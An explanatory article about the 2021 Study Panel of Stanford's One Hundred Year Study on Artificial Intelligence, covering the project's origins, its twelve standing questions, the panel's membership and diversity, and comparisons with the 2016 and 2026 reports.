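# The 2021 Study Panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence: members, questions and working process

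## How AI100 works and how the 2021 panel came about

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that its founders meant to last at least a century. Every five years it brings together a panel of experts to write a public report on how AI is developing and how it affects people's lives. Reports have come out in 2016, 2021 and 2026. This design is called a longitudinal study because it examines the same subject repeatedly to track change over time.

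A 17-member panel chaired by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). The panel was the first to work from a list of questions that later panels could answer again. The next panel did so in 2026, taking up 12 standing questions and comparing developments since 2021 with what Littman's panel had written (Smith, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, 2026).

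In the preface to the 2021 report, the committee that oversees AI100 says its reports differ from others on AI because insiders write them and because the study is repeated. These insiders have worked for years building AI systems or studying their social effects. The committee wants to reach the general public, industry, governments from the local to the international level, and AI researchers and the institutions that fund them.

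### From Asilomar to Stanford

AI100 was the idea of Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008–09, he commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. One group of participants looked at near-term opportunities and worries, another at more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third at law and ethics. In February 2009 they met for three days at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to compare findings. Horvitz had intended a largely internal reflection by the field, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who chaired AI100's first oversight committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who chaired its first panel. The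 short report from Asilomar drew interest well outside the field.

AI100 keeps the general form of the AAAI study but repeats it. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo laying out the plan, Horvitz (2014) explained that this was because many of the AAAI study's questions were too big for a single gathering to settle. He wanted a programme of continued monitoring that would build up an archive, and he thought a university would be the most stable host. He proposed it to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014. The university accepted the proposal that June, and the project started late that year, in December according to Grosz and Stone.

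Horvitz's memo lists 18 possible topics. Some concern missed opportunities, such as the slow spread of proven AI methods into hospitals. Horvitz expected such delays to keep doing more harm than the dangers that worried other people. Other topics concern those dangers, such as stealthy political persuasion, criminal malware, autonomous weapons and loss of control over very capable machines. He also asked how well people had predicted advances in AI in the past, a question that AI100's own earlier reports could help answer.

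### Committee, chair and panel

The memo also makes a Standing Committee with rotating membership responsible for the project as a whole, and a Faculty Director at Stanford responsible for administration and the programme of activities. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and computer science, was Faculty Director at the launch and still held the post in 2021.

The Standing Committee recruits a Study Panel for each report and can give it terms of reference, which AI100 calls a charge. The panel spends about a year assessing the field and writes a report with recommendations. The committee then takes the findings to the people and organisations that might use them. It can also order special studies between reports.

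The Standing Committee has a good deal of influence over the panel's reports, although it does not write them. In 2015 it recruited Stone as chair and chose the other panel members with him. It also picks the subject and geographical scope, and for the 2021 report it proposed the questions as well.

### What the 2016 report covered and left out

The founders had expected several years to plan the first report. Grosz and Stone recall that within a few months AI was entering daily life and attracting so much public attention that the committee had to shorten the schedule. In the committee's charge, ready by August 2015, Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015, *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*) asked the panel to identify possible advances over the next 15 years and their effects on daily life, and to consider how design and policy might improve those effects.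 The panel published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, on 1 September 2016.

The report is about life in a typical North American city. The committee had also considered a general survey of AI's subfields and a close study of one technology or industry. It chose cities because many AI technologies were likely to come together there in people's lives. The report covers only North America because the panel did not have time to cover the variety of the world's cities adequately. The panel examined the previous 15 years and the next 15 in each of eight areas (transport, household and service robots, health, schooling, policing and public safety, communities with few resources, work, and entertainment).

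The report did not cover military AI. Grosz and Stone attribute this to its focus on urban life, and they expected later panels to cover the subject. It was still a large omission, because warfare had been on Horvitz's list from the start.

Newspapers and broadcasters covered the report widely, the White House science office drew on it for a series of workshops, and teachers used it in AI courses. Some readers noticed that the panel's members came from too few disciplines and places. Grosz and Stone acknowledge this and attribute it to the short schedule.

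### A larger committee and an open call

The Standing Committee began by changing its own membership. The 2015 charge has seven authors: Grosz, Altman, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, Deirdre Mulligan and Yoav Shoham. By 2021 the committee had 13 members, and of the original seven only Grosz and Altman remained. Stone had become its chair, so the person who led the 2016 report now led the body that was putting right its shortcomings. The other ten were:

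- Erik Brynjolfsson and Percy Liang, Stanford University
- Sheila McIlraith, University of Toronto, who chairs the committee today
- Mary L. Gray, Microsoft Research
- Patrick Lin, California Polytechnic State University
- Judy Wajcman, London School of Economics and the Alan Turing Institute
- Vincent Conitzer, Duke University and the University of Oxford
- James Manyika, McKinsey & Company
- Ayanna Howard, Ohio State University
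- Liz Sonenberg, University of Melbourne

Gray is an anthropologist, Lin a philosopher and Wajcman a sociologist. The committee says it expanded to gain expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and their fields fit that aim.

In March 2018 the committee invited outsiders to propose workshops. Wright (2018), in *AI100 Call for Proposals*, told computer scientists that the committee was offering $15,000 for each of two workshops, with perhaps a third later, and hoped participants would include historians, anthropologists, economists, lawyers and people from business and government. The fuller text in HPCwire's *Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence Call for Participation* (2018) describes two rounds of selection. Applicants sent a 500-word abstract by 23 April, and no more than ten finalists then wrote a proposal of up to 2,500 words by 29 June. The committee received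 more than 100 submissions from around the world and funded two.

In the 2021 preface, the committee calls the workshops a response to feedback on the 2016 report. Stanford News' *Stanford-led snapshot of artificial intelligence reveals challenges* (2019) instead reports that the technology was moving faster than expected and the organisers saw issues to discuss before the next report was due. Both may be true, but the 2018 call fits the preface better, because there the committee presented the workshops as preparation for the next study and expected their results to "form the substance of the 2020 AI100 Report". In the end, only two of the 14 questions in the finished report came from the workshops, and the other 12 are the standing questions.

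### The two workshops

"Coding Caring" was a two-day meeting at Stanford in May 2019 on the use of AI in caring for people. Its organisers were Thomas Arnold, Morgan Currie, Andrew Elder, Jessica Feldman, Johannes Himmelreich and Fay Niker. The project page at Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, gives examples such as devices that supervise children, pet avatars that watch over dementia patients and chatbots for veterans with post-traumatic stress. The organisers wanted to know what idea of care was already built into such products, and whether a machine could really be attentive or compassionate. They also planned to look at the economics, including the new labour relationships that arise when someone provides intimate care remotely from another country.

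The participants included designers, people from the health and AI industries, and scholars of bioethics, political theory and labour. They concluded that engineers cannot encode care itself, and that new devices should support the relationship between caregivers and the people they care for. "Care is not a problem to be solved," Niker told Stanford News. She was baffled by the idea of a technical fix for loneliness.

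"Prediction in Practice" followed in June 2019, also over two days, at Cornell Tech in New York. Three groups ran it: Cornell's AI, Policy, and Practice Initiative, Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative, and Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice. The individual organisers were Solon Barocas, Miranda Bogen, Jon Kleinberg, Karen Levy, Helen Nissenbaum and David Robinson. The funding came from an AI100 grant, the MacArthur Foundation and the Cornell Center for the Social Sciences.

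This workshop dealt with systems that predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will appear in court, and with public bodies that act on the predictions. Participants included people who had built or run such systems in the public sector and researchers from computer science, anthropology, social work, philosophy and law. A recurring worry was that models are trained on past data and then used as if the world had not changed, so participants proposed expiry dates for predictive models. Robinson added that the people who read a model's output need as much scrutiny as the model, because the decision comes from both.

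In *How are AI-driven predictions made in high-stakes public contexts*, the section of AI100's 2021 report based on this workshop, the panel again asks whether models should have expiry dates. Its example is the pandemic, when shopping, traffic and emergency-room visits changed so quickly that models trained on older data might no longer be accurate. In this case at least, the workshop gave the panel a specific proposal as well as a topic.

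### The charge and the calendar

The Standing Committee drew on the workshops' findings when it wrote its charge to the new panel. It also used the AI Index, an annual collection of AI data that began as an offshoot of AI100. It called the charge "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". The title refers to systems that affect people in critical and personal ways, and the committee's examples are loan approvals, criminal sentencing, healthcare, emotional care and online recommendations. Several of these are close to the subjects of the two workshops.

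The committee asked the 2021 panel about people and societies worldwide, whereas the 2016 panel had considered only North American cities. It also asked the new panel to review the 2016 report and identify what had changed. The committee acknowledged that even this wider scope left gaps. Military AI, absent in 2016, appeared only as a case study in the panel's answer on how governments should act, and the committee noted that opinion on the subject was still evolving. By 2026 the subject had become more prominent, with Smith's summary of the third report listing the use of AI in active conflicts among the 12 main takeaways.

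The date of the charge is unclear. In the preface the committee places it in the summer of 2019, but the link beside that date reads "2020 Charge", and the linked web page also has 2020 in its name. The year most likely refers to the planned report, not to when the charge was written. The committee had been speaking of a 2020 report since its call for workshops, and Niker still called it "the AI2020 report" in November 2019. Summer 2019 still seems early, because the written report on one of the workshops, *Coding Caring* by Niker, Himmelreich and colleagues (2019), is dated 31 October 2019. If the committee finished the charge that summer, it must have relied on drafts or on what it had heard from the participants. It may also have revised the text in 2020, before the panel started.

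The committee recruited Littman as chair, and the panel began work in mid-autumn 2020, more than a year after the summer of the charge. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had ruled out in-person meetings. In the preface, the committee does not give the date it recruited Littman or explain the gap.

The writing took about eleven months, close to the year Horvitz had allowed for in 2014. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence AI100 2021 report released* (2021) dates the report's publication to 16 September 2021. Altman, Stone and Littman led a public online event about the report on 28 September, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2021). Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2022) posted an 82-page version of *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* on the preprint server arXiv on 27 October 2022.

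## The standing questions and what they were meant to do

The 12 standing questions are the part of the charge that the Standing Committee meant to keep using after Littman's panel. In the preface to the 2021 report, the committee says it wanted to set a precedent for every future panel, and it credits the reasoning to Horvitz, who had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line. Comparing answers to the same question across two reports should show which way AI is moving as well as where it stands.

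The 2021 report numbers the standing questions SQ1 to SQ12. The two questions from the workshops, WQ1 and WQ2, were for this panel only. The panel also commented on passages of the 2016 report in an appendix of annotations, because the committee had asked it to review that report.

Without the annotations, the 2021 report would have had little connection to the first one. The 2016 panel had no standing questions to answer, so the 2021 answers were the first set, and the second came in 2026. The 2016 and 2021 reports could show AI's direction only where they covered the same subjects. On transport, for example, the 2021 panel could report that the rapid progress people had predicted in fully autonomous driving had not happened. Sonenberg and Walsh (2021), members of the committee and the panel respectively, were therefore somewhat premature in writing that two points define a line and that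 the second report thus shows AI's direction. GeekWire quoted Stone, then the committee's chair, calling the 2021 report "a wonderful template for future study panels".

### The 12 questions

AI100 numbers the questions but does not group them. The questions require four kinds of answer, some much easier to compare over time than others.

| What it asks for | Number | Question in short form |
|---|---|---|
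| Description | SQ1 | Which pictures reflect important progress in AI and its influences? |
| Description | SQ2 | What are the most important advances in AI? |
| Description | SQ4 | How much progress has there been in understanding human intelligence? |
| Description | SQ11 | How has AI affected socioeconomic relationships? |
| Description and recommendation | SQ6 | How has public sentiment towards AI evolved, and how should experts inform the public? |
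| Forecast | SQ5 | What are the prospects for more general AI? |
| Forecast | SQ12 | Does "building in how we think" work as an engineering strategy in the long run? |
| Judgment | SQ3 | What are the most inspiring open grand challenges? |
| Judgment | SQ9 | What are the most promising opportunities? |
| Judgment | SQ10 | What are the most pressing dangers? |
| Recommendation | SQ7 | How should governments act to ensure responsible AI? |
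| Recommendation | SQ8 | What should the roles of academia and industry be? |

The boundaries between description and judgment are loose. A panel answering SQ2 has to describe advances, but it also has to judge which are the "most important". Other questions require similar judgments about the most inspiring challenges, the most promising opportunities and the most pressing dangers. Two panels could choose differently even if nothing had changed in the years between them.

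The workshop questions are longer and narrower. WQ1 is about how public bodies make high-stakes predictions with AI, and what policymakers need to consider before using them. WQ2 covers the main challenges and opportunities in using AI to provide physical and emotional care. The panel's summaries, in AI100's *Workshop Questions and Responses*, are largely advice. On WQ1, the panel says that the most successful predictive systems are those carefully integrated into existing institutions and practices. On WQ2, it agrees with the workshop that technology should support caring relationships. Later panels don't have to return to either subject, so the series may never include later answers to compare with these.

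### Pictures and "building in how we think"

SQ1 is an odd question for a written report, and the panel answered it in one sentence, saying that each of the sections that follow includes a picture. This is a sensible way to illustrate a report, because each picture sits beside the relevant text, but it is less useful for a longitudinal study. The answer contains no claim that a later panel could confirm or dispute, so readers who compare the pictures from several reports will have to work out for themselves what has changed.

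SQ12 concerns a long-running disagreement among AI researchers about whether to build human knowledge of a problem into a system or to use general methods and let the system learn. Its wording closely follows *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), published in March 2019, not long before the committee wrote its charge. Sutton argued that building in "how we think we think" does not work in the long run. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers who coded in expert knowledge made early gains and then lost to general methods that used much more computing power. The committee appears to have turned his conclusion into a question.

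The 2021 panel only partly agreed with Sutton. It accepted that general methods such as deep learning had overtaken hand-designed ones in the 2010s. But it thought these methods were now reaching limits, including the supply of data and computing power, and that these limits were pushing engineers back towards specialised components.

### The first reuse, in 2026

The third panel published *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, chaired the panel. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had 12 members, including Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh. Walsh had also served on the 2021 panel. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three more members, all working in Germany: Lucie Flek of the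 University of Bonn, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

The panel added two "deep dives" to its 12 standing questions, one on geopolitics and one on scaling, which means building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. AI100 says on its website that it returns to "the same standing questions" every five years. Neither Smith's summary of the report nor Stanford HAI's description of Wooldridge's talk about it mentions any question that the committee dropped, added or reworded.

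Both reports combine 12 fixed questions with two subjects chosen for the time, and the clear change is in those two subjects. The 2021 panel had workshop questions on public-sector prediction and on care, which dealt with AI's effects on people in vulnerable situations. The 2026 panel instead had deep dives on how companies build the largest systems and which countries control them.

The 2026 report also opens with 12 takeaways, but these do not correspond to the answers to the 12 questions. Several takeaways concern risk and security, and none concerns the understanding of human intelligence, the subject of SQ4. Comparing the panels therefore requires reading their answers to the questions.

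### What a changed answer can show

The argument for standing questions is that a changed answer shows that the field has changed, provided that the question stays the same, successive panels are comparable, and their answers reflect the state of the field.

The 2026 report supports the premise that the question stays the same, at least in its wording. This is not guaranteed to continue, because the 2021 preface says only that future panels could "potentially" answer the questions, and the Standing Committee still frames the questions for each report.

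A question's meaning can also change over five years even if its wording doesn't. AI100 expects each panel to review progress since the previous report, so SQ2 covers a new period each time. SQ3 covers only open challenges, so a challenge drops off the list once someone meets it. SQ5 concerns "more general" AI, and what counts as more general depends on what already exists. In 2021 the panel described the field as still far from fully general systems. By 2026, Constantin reports, Wooldridge was saying that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday use by millions of people.

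The premise that the panels are comparable is weaker. Littman's 17 members could not meet in person, but some of Wooldridge's 12 did. Rahwan recalled in an hpd interview, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*, that several authors met at a conference in Singapore and that the panel made most of its progress at an intensive writing workshop in Oxford early in 2026. Many rounds of comments followed, some from the Standing Committee. A smaller panel working partly in person may well write a bolder text than a larger one working over video calls, regardless of what has happened in AI.

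Walsh served on both panels and the committee had a part in both reports, which provides some continuity. The 2026 panel's comparison with the previous report keeps the two reports on the same subjects, but it makes the later answers less independent, because a panel that looks for its predecessor's mistakes will probably find some. AI100 could measure the effect of changing the panel's members by asking a few former members to answer the questions again, separately from the new panel. If their answers had changed as much as the new panel's, the new membership would be unlikely to explain the change.

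The remaining premise, that the answers keep up with the field, has the most evidence against it, much of it from the 2026 panel. Rahwan told hpd that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject. He attributes this partly to the surprising power of scaling, because progress normally depends on new ideas, but larger models and more data achieved a great deal without them.

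Wooldridge's talk took up the same failure. According to Stanford HAI's description, it would address why insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models. The 2021 panel knew it well and, in its answer to SQ5, called it the go-to approach for processing language, but did not anticipate the effect of making it much bigger.

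SQ12 shows how such an error affects a comparison. In 2021 the panel thought general methods were reaching their limits. In 2026 the next panel credited scaling, itself a general method, with the chief advances of the period, but added that scaling was running into shortages of data and computing power. Because general methods produced five years of rapid progress after the first warning, there is reason to treat the second with caution. The 2026 panel may still be right, and it specifically expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

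How much readers can learn about AI from a changed answer therefore depends on the kind of question. A changed forecast means that the experts have changed their minds, though AI may have been on the same course all along. A changed recommendation may have a political cause. For example, the 2026 panel reports that governments increasingly frame AI policy in terms of national security, which could change the answer to SQ7 even if the technology had not changed. Descriptions fit Horvitz's idea best, especially where people outside the panel can check them.

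### Mathematical discovery, then and now

One item in the answer to SQ3 can be checked in this way. The 2021 panel reported remarkable progress on several challenge problems, such as answering questions after reading a textbook, helping drivers avoid accidents and translating speech in real time. It said other challenges remained open, and gave the example of "making independent mathematical discoveries".

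In 2026 the new panel listed mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming, along with software development and the creative industries, and noted that people had believed all three to be beyond AI's reach. The German version of the takeaways, in idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), adds that AI is cutting scientific work that once took years down to months or weeks. The panel also says that AI raises many new grand challenges for science, which should give future panels material for SQ3.

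Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how far AI had advanced. *AI agents solve Navier-Stokes with a checkable proof* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September, roughly 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for years as a working assumption, holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

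The change here is in AI rather than in the panel, because a Lean check gives the same result whoever sits on the committee. The one doubt is over what "independent" means, since the 2021 panel's summary does not define it. People had posed both problems long before the models solved them, and already considered them important. If independence includes deciding what is worth proving, these two results do not settle whether the models worked independently, though they are still far from where AI stood in 2021.

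AI's proofs of theorems that generations of mathematicians could not prove also count against the 2021 panel's answer to SQ5. The panel expected AI to remain very far from human abilities unless developers connected it more closely to the physical world, and proving theorems requires no such connection.

The comparison works because the 2021 panel named a challenge with a clear end point. The same answer describes a much larger challenge: to build machines that cooperate seamlessly with people and make decisions in line with "fluid and complex human values". No program can check whether anyone has done that. If the 2031 panel reports great progress, readers will have trouble telling whether the machines have improved or the panel has lowered its standard. The 2021 panel considered this larger challenge the overarching one, and it warned that research too closely tuned to concrete benchmarks,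 the kind of goal that standing questions track best, could lead away from it.

Timing is another weakness. The 2026 panel did most of its work on the text early in the year, before either of the autumn results, so its statement about mathematics probably rests mainly on earlier achievements. The panel wrote in its last takeaway, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The two reports show that AI went from making no independent discoveries to transforming mathematics within five years, but not that two famous problems were solved within about seven weeks near the end of that time. Two reports can show only the average rate of change between them, so readers will need a third set of answers, due in 2031, to see from the standing questions whether progress is speeding up.

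## Who sat on the panel and what they brought

Eight of the 17 members of Littman's panel were computer scientists or roboticists, and the other nine came from law, the social sciences, philosophy and technology policy. The table gives each member's post and field in 2021, taken from the list and biographies in AI100's report.

| Member | Affiliation in 2021 | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael L. Littman (chair) | Brown University | US | Computer science (reinforcement learning) |
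| Ifeoma Ajunwa | University of North Carolina | US | Law and sociology (workplace technology) |
| Guy Berger | LinkedIn | US | Economics (labour market) |
| Craig Boutilier | Google | US | Computer science (decision-making, recommender systems) |
| Morgan Currie | University of Edinburgh | UK | Information studies (data and the welfare state) |
| Finale Doshi-Velez | Harvard University | US | Computer science (machine learning for healthcare) |
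| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto | Canada | Law and economics (regulation, social norms) |
| Michael C. Horowitz | University of Pennsylvania | US | Political science (military innovation) |
| Charles Isbell | Georgia Institute of Technology | US | Computer science (machine learning) |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Sony AI; Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology | Japan | Computer science (AI for scientific discovery) |
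| Karen Levy | Cornell University | US | Sociology and law (data-intensive technologies) |
| Terah Lyons | None listed | US | Technology policy |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute; Portland State University | US | Computer science (abstraction and analogy) |
| Julie Shah | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | US | Robotics (human–robot teamwork) |
| Steven Sloman | Brown University | US | Psychology (reasoning, collective knowledge) |
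| Shannon Vallor | University of Edinburgh | UK | Philosophy (ethics of data and AI) |
| Toby Walsh | University of New South Wales | Australia | Computer science (automated reasoning) |

Thirteen members held university posts and three worked for companies. Kitano did both, but is counted only in the second group because he ran Sony AI and Sony Computer Science Laboratories. Lyons, who was in neither group, had been the founding executive director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies set up, and had earlier advised the White House on technology policy.

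Twelve members worked in the United States, two in the United Kingdom, and one each in Canada, Japan and Australia. These figures are based on employer, so the American count includes Boutilier, a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada. It also includes Lyons, whose biography lists only American posts.

In Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman described the panel as almost half social scientists and half computer scientists. That is about right if "social scientists" includes the lawyers, the philosopher and the policy specialist.

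### How the committee chose them

The Standing Committee invited Littman, its first choice for chair, and then worked with him to fill the other places, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*. Stone told the newspaper that the committee valued Littman's expertise, his wish to reach the public and his ability to reconcile different views. Littman's biography shows experience in public outreach, including a fellowship in public engagement with AI and a past role as communications co-chair of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

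Stone also said the committee wanted a large variety of perspectives. He did not explain how it found candidates for the other 16 places, and the preface does not cover this either. The committee had held an open call for the 2019 workshops but filled the panel by invitation.

At least seven members had ties to AI100 or to people on its committee. Currie had helped organise the "Coding Caring" workshop, and Levy had helped organise "Prediction in Practice". Shah was the only member who had also served on the 2016 panel. Boutilier had attended the Asilomar meeting in 2009. Lyons helped steer the AI Index. Hadfield directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, where McIlraith, a committee member, was associate director. Kitano was chief executive of Sony AI, and Stone, also a committee member, was executive director of its American arm.

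Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field whose senior people mostly know one another, and Currie and Levy were obvious choices for a panel that had to answer questions from their own workshops. Kitano's selection is more awkward because he and Stone both had Sony affiliations, and Stone chaired the committee that helped select him. The report lists both affiliations, so readers can see the connection.

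### What seven of them were known for

Seven members give a fair idea of the panel's range. All except Vallor were on the programme of AI100's public event about the report, as were Levy and Lyons. Stanford HAI's *AI100 Speakers* has the full list.

Littman had spent his career on reinforcement learning. His 1994 paper *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extended the method from a single learner to several learners whose interests may conflict. He had also worked on programs that solve crosswords, according to the profile *Michael Littman*.

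Mitchell studied how people and machines form abstractions and analogies. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), she argued that the AI of the time could do well on narrow tasks and still fail in unexpected ways, because it did not understand what it was processing.

Doshi-Velez worked on machine learning for healthcare, where a doctor may need to know why a model recommends a treatment. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), she and Been Kim set out three ways to test an explanation: with real users on a real task, with people on a simplified task, and with a formal measure that requires no people.

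Hadfield applied economics and contract law to the problem of making AI do what people want. She and Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), which starts from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. People rely on courts and shared norms to fill the gaps, and the two argued that AI systems would need something similar.

Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to examine which character traits people need to live well with new technologies. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she had raised concerns about what caregivers themselves might lose when robots are used in care.

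Walsh had worked on automated reasoning and constraint programming, in which a computer searches for solutions that satisfy a set of rules. He had written books for general readers, including *2062: The World That AI Made* (2018), and had helped release an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

Horowitz studied why some armed forces adopt new technologies and others don't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that adoption depends on what an innovation costs and how much a military must reorganise to use it. He had also worked in the US Defense Department's policy office.

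The report credits its text to the whole panel, so readers mostly have to infer who wrote what. Hadfield, however, took the lead on SQ3, the question about grand challenges, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* (2021). Judging only by their fields, Horowitz and Walsh probably contributed to the military part of SQ7, Sloman to SQ4 on human intelligence, Levy to WQ1, and Currie and Vallor to WQ2.

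### The insider's view

The "insiders" in the preface include both people who build AI and people who study its effects on society, if this has been their main work for many years. In the abstract of the 2022 preprint, AI100 goes further and calls each of the 17 panel members "deeply rooted in AI research".

Thirteen members clearly meet the committee's definition: the eight technical researchers and the five who study the law, ethics or social effects of data and AI (Ajunwa, Currie, Hadfield, Levy and Vallor). The other four are less clear cases. Sloman studies human thought, Berger studies the job market, and Horowitz studies international politics, with AI as one interest among several. Lyons had worked on AI policy for years, but more as an official and a director than as a researcher. The preface's claim is therefore roughly fair, but the abstract's is exaggerated.

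The best argument for insiders is that they can tell how hard something is. In the Brown University article, Littman gives the example of artificial backgrounds in video calls. The software has to separate a person from the room behind them in real time on an ordinary computer, though most people would see nothing remarkable in the result. He said that five years earlier this might have worked in a laboratory. Insiders can also speak with some authority about their field's mistakes. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that AI researchers had built recommendation systems with largely good intentions and that the result had become "a little bit monstrous".

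But insiders have a stake in the field they are assessing. Three of the panel's members worked for companies that build or use AI, and Vallor had been a visiting researcher at Google. The panel also recommended more federal investment in data and computing resources. That recommendation may still be right, but some of the panel's academics stood to benefit from it, because university researchers would be among the first to use those resources.

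There is little sign that self-interest determined the panel's position on regulation. The panel notes in its annotations that it put considerably less emphasis on removing impediments than the previous panel did, and gave more support to oversight and restrictions.

A subtler problem is that experts tend to think their own subject is important. In SQ3, the panel names three broad challenges for AI, including "normativity", the ability to notice and follow social norms. Hadfield led that answer, and her biography describes her research as the science of normativity. In SQ4, the panel gives a prominent place to the view that human intelligence is collective. Sloman had co-written a book on that view, *The Knowledge Illusion: Why We Never Think Alone*. The annotations also recommend a conference talk by Isbell. All three may deserve the attention, and a panel should use its experts' knowledge.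 Still, a panel with different specialists might well have picked different topics, which makes it harder to compare this panel's answers with those of later panels.

The panel's largest blind spot was language models. None of the 17 biographies lists them as a current research interest. Only Kitano's mentions natural language processing, in reference to his earlier work at Carnegie Mellon University. This may have contributed to the panel's failure to foresee what larger models would do, although a specialist could easily have missed it too. According to Smith's summary, the 2026 panel thinks few people predicted where AI would be.

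Changing views of extreme risks are also a reason not to let insiders alone decide which fears are reasonable. Grosz and Stone write that the 2016 panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. The 2021 panel likewise did not envisage superintelligent machines taking over the world. By 2026 its successors were reporting that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" had begun to emerge, though they did not mean that a takeover was under way.

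People who work in AI don't necessarily know how everyone else feels about it, and they could be misled if they took heavy use as a sign of approval. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* includes a Gallup poll of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, taken in early 2026. The share who felt excited about AI had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%, even though about half of this generation used AI daily or weekly.

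AI100 has kept the label anyway. Stanford HAI's *Mike Wooldridge* (2026), the notice for a talk on the third report, describes the Standing Committee as a group of "AI insiders around the world".

### How diverse the panel was

The preface also describes the panel as diverse in scholarly specialty, home region, gender and career stage. The committee had described the first panel in almost the same way in the preface to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), but Grosz and Stone later conceded that the first panel had fallen short. The committee's description is therefore weak evidence, but the two membership lists can be compared directly.

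| | 2016 panel | 2021 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 | 17 |
| Technical fields | 14 | 8 |
| Law, social sciences, philosophy and policy | 3 | 9 |
| Women | 5 | 9 |
| Working in the US | 14 | 12 |
| Working outside North America | 2 | 4 |
| Countries | 4 | 5 |
| Universities | 13 | 13 |
| Companies | 3 | 3 |
| Other, or none listed | 1 | 1 |

The 2016 list gives affiliations but no fields, so the 2016 count by field relies on what the members were known for. The three members from outside the technical fields were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo, and AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies. William Press, a physicist and computational biologist, counts as technical. The "other" member in 2016 was Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

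The committee's claim about fields and gender is well supported. The number of members from outside the technical fields tripled, and women went from fewer than a third of the panel to just over half. The range of disciplines was even wider than the preface suggests, because its list leaves out philosophy and psychology. The biographies also support the claim about career stage, with posts ranging from lecturer and assistant professor to dean and chief executive.

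All 17 members of the 2021 panel worked in rich countries, and the panel had only two fewer members in the United States than the 2016 panel. The 2016 panel had to write only about North American cities, yet it had a member in India (Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan) and one in Israel (Sarit Kraus). The 2021 panel was supposed to consider societies worldwide, but it had nobody working in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, China, or South or South-East Asia. It also had nobody working in mainland Europe, whereas the 2026 panel included Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, as Winter reports.

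Members may have come from more places than their employers' locations suggest. The preface mentions "home geographic regions", which could mean where members grew up, and the biographies don't include that information. But someone who has left a country usually knows less about how its hospitals or police are using AI today than someone who works there.

The panel still lacked experts from several fields. It wrote about diagnosis and treatment without a practising doctor, although Doshi-Velez knew the technical side, and it thanked 22 outside colleagues by name for help on technical issues such as AI in healthcare. It had no specialist in education or the environment, and no historian or anthropologist, though the committee had hoped to attract both to the workshops. The committee had brought in more kinds of scholar but very few people who weren't scholars. Everyone except Lyons had a doctorate,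 and nobody's main job was in a government department, a hospital or a school.

The new mix of members also matters when comparing the report with the first one. Hadfield told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the 2016 report had treated risks only briefly and that much greater concern about them was a key shift in 2021. AI was in wider use by then and had done more visible harm. But the panel also had three times as many members trained in law, society or ethics, who would probably have written more about harm even in 2016. Shah could compare the two panels from experience, and she led the work on the annotations, commenting on the first report, which she had helped to write.

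## How the panel drafted and agreed on the report

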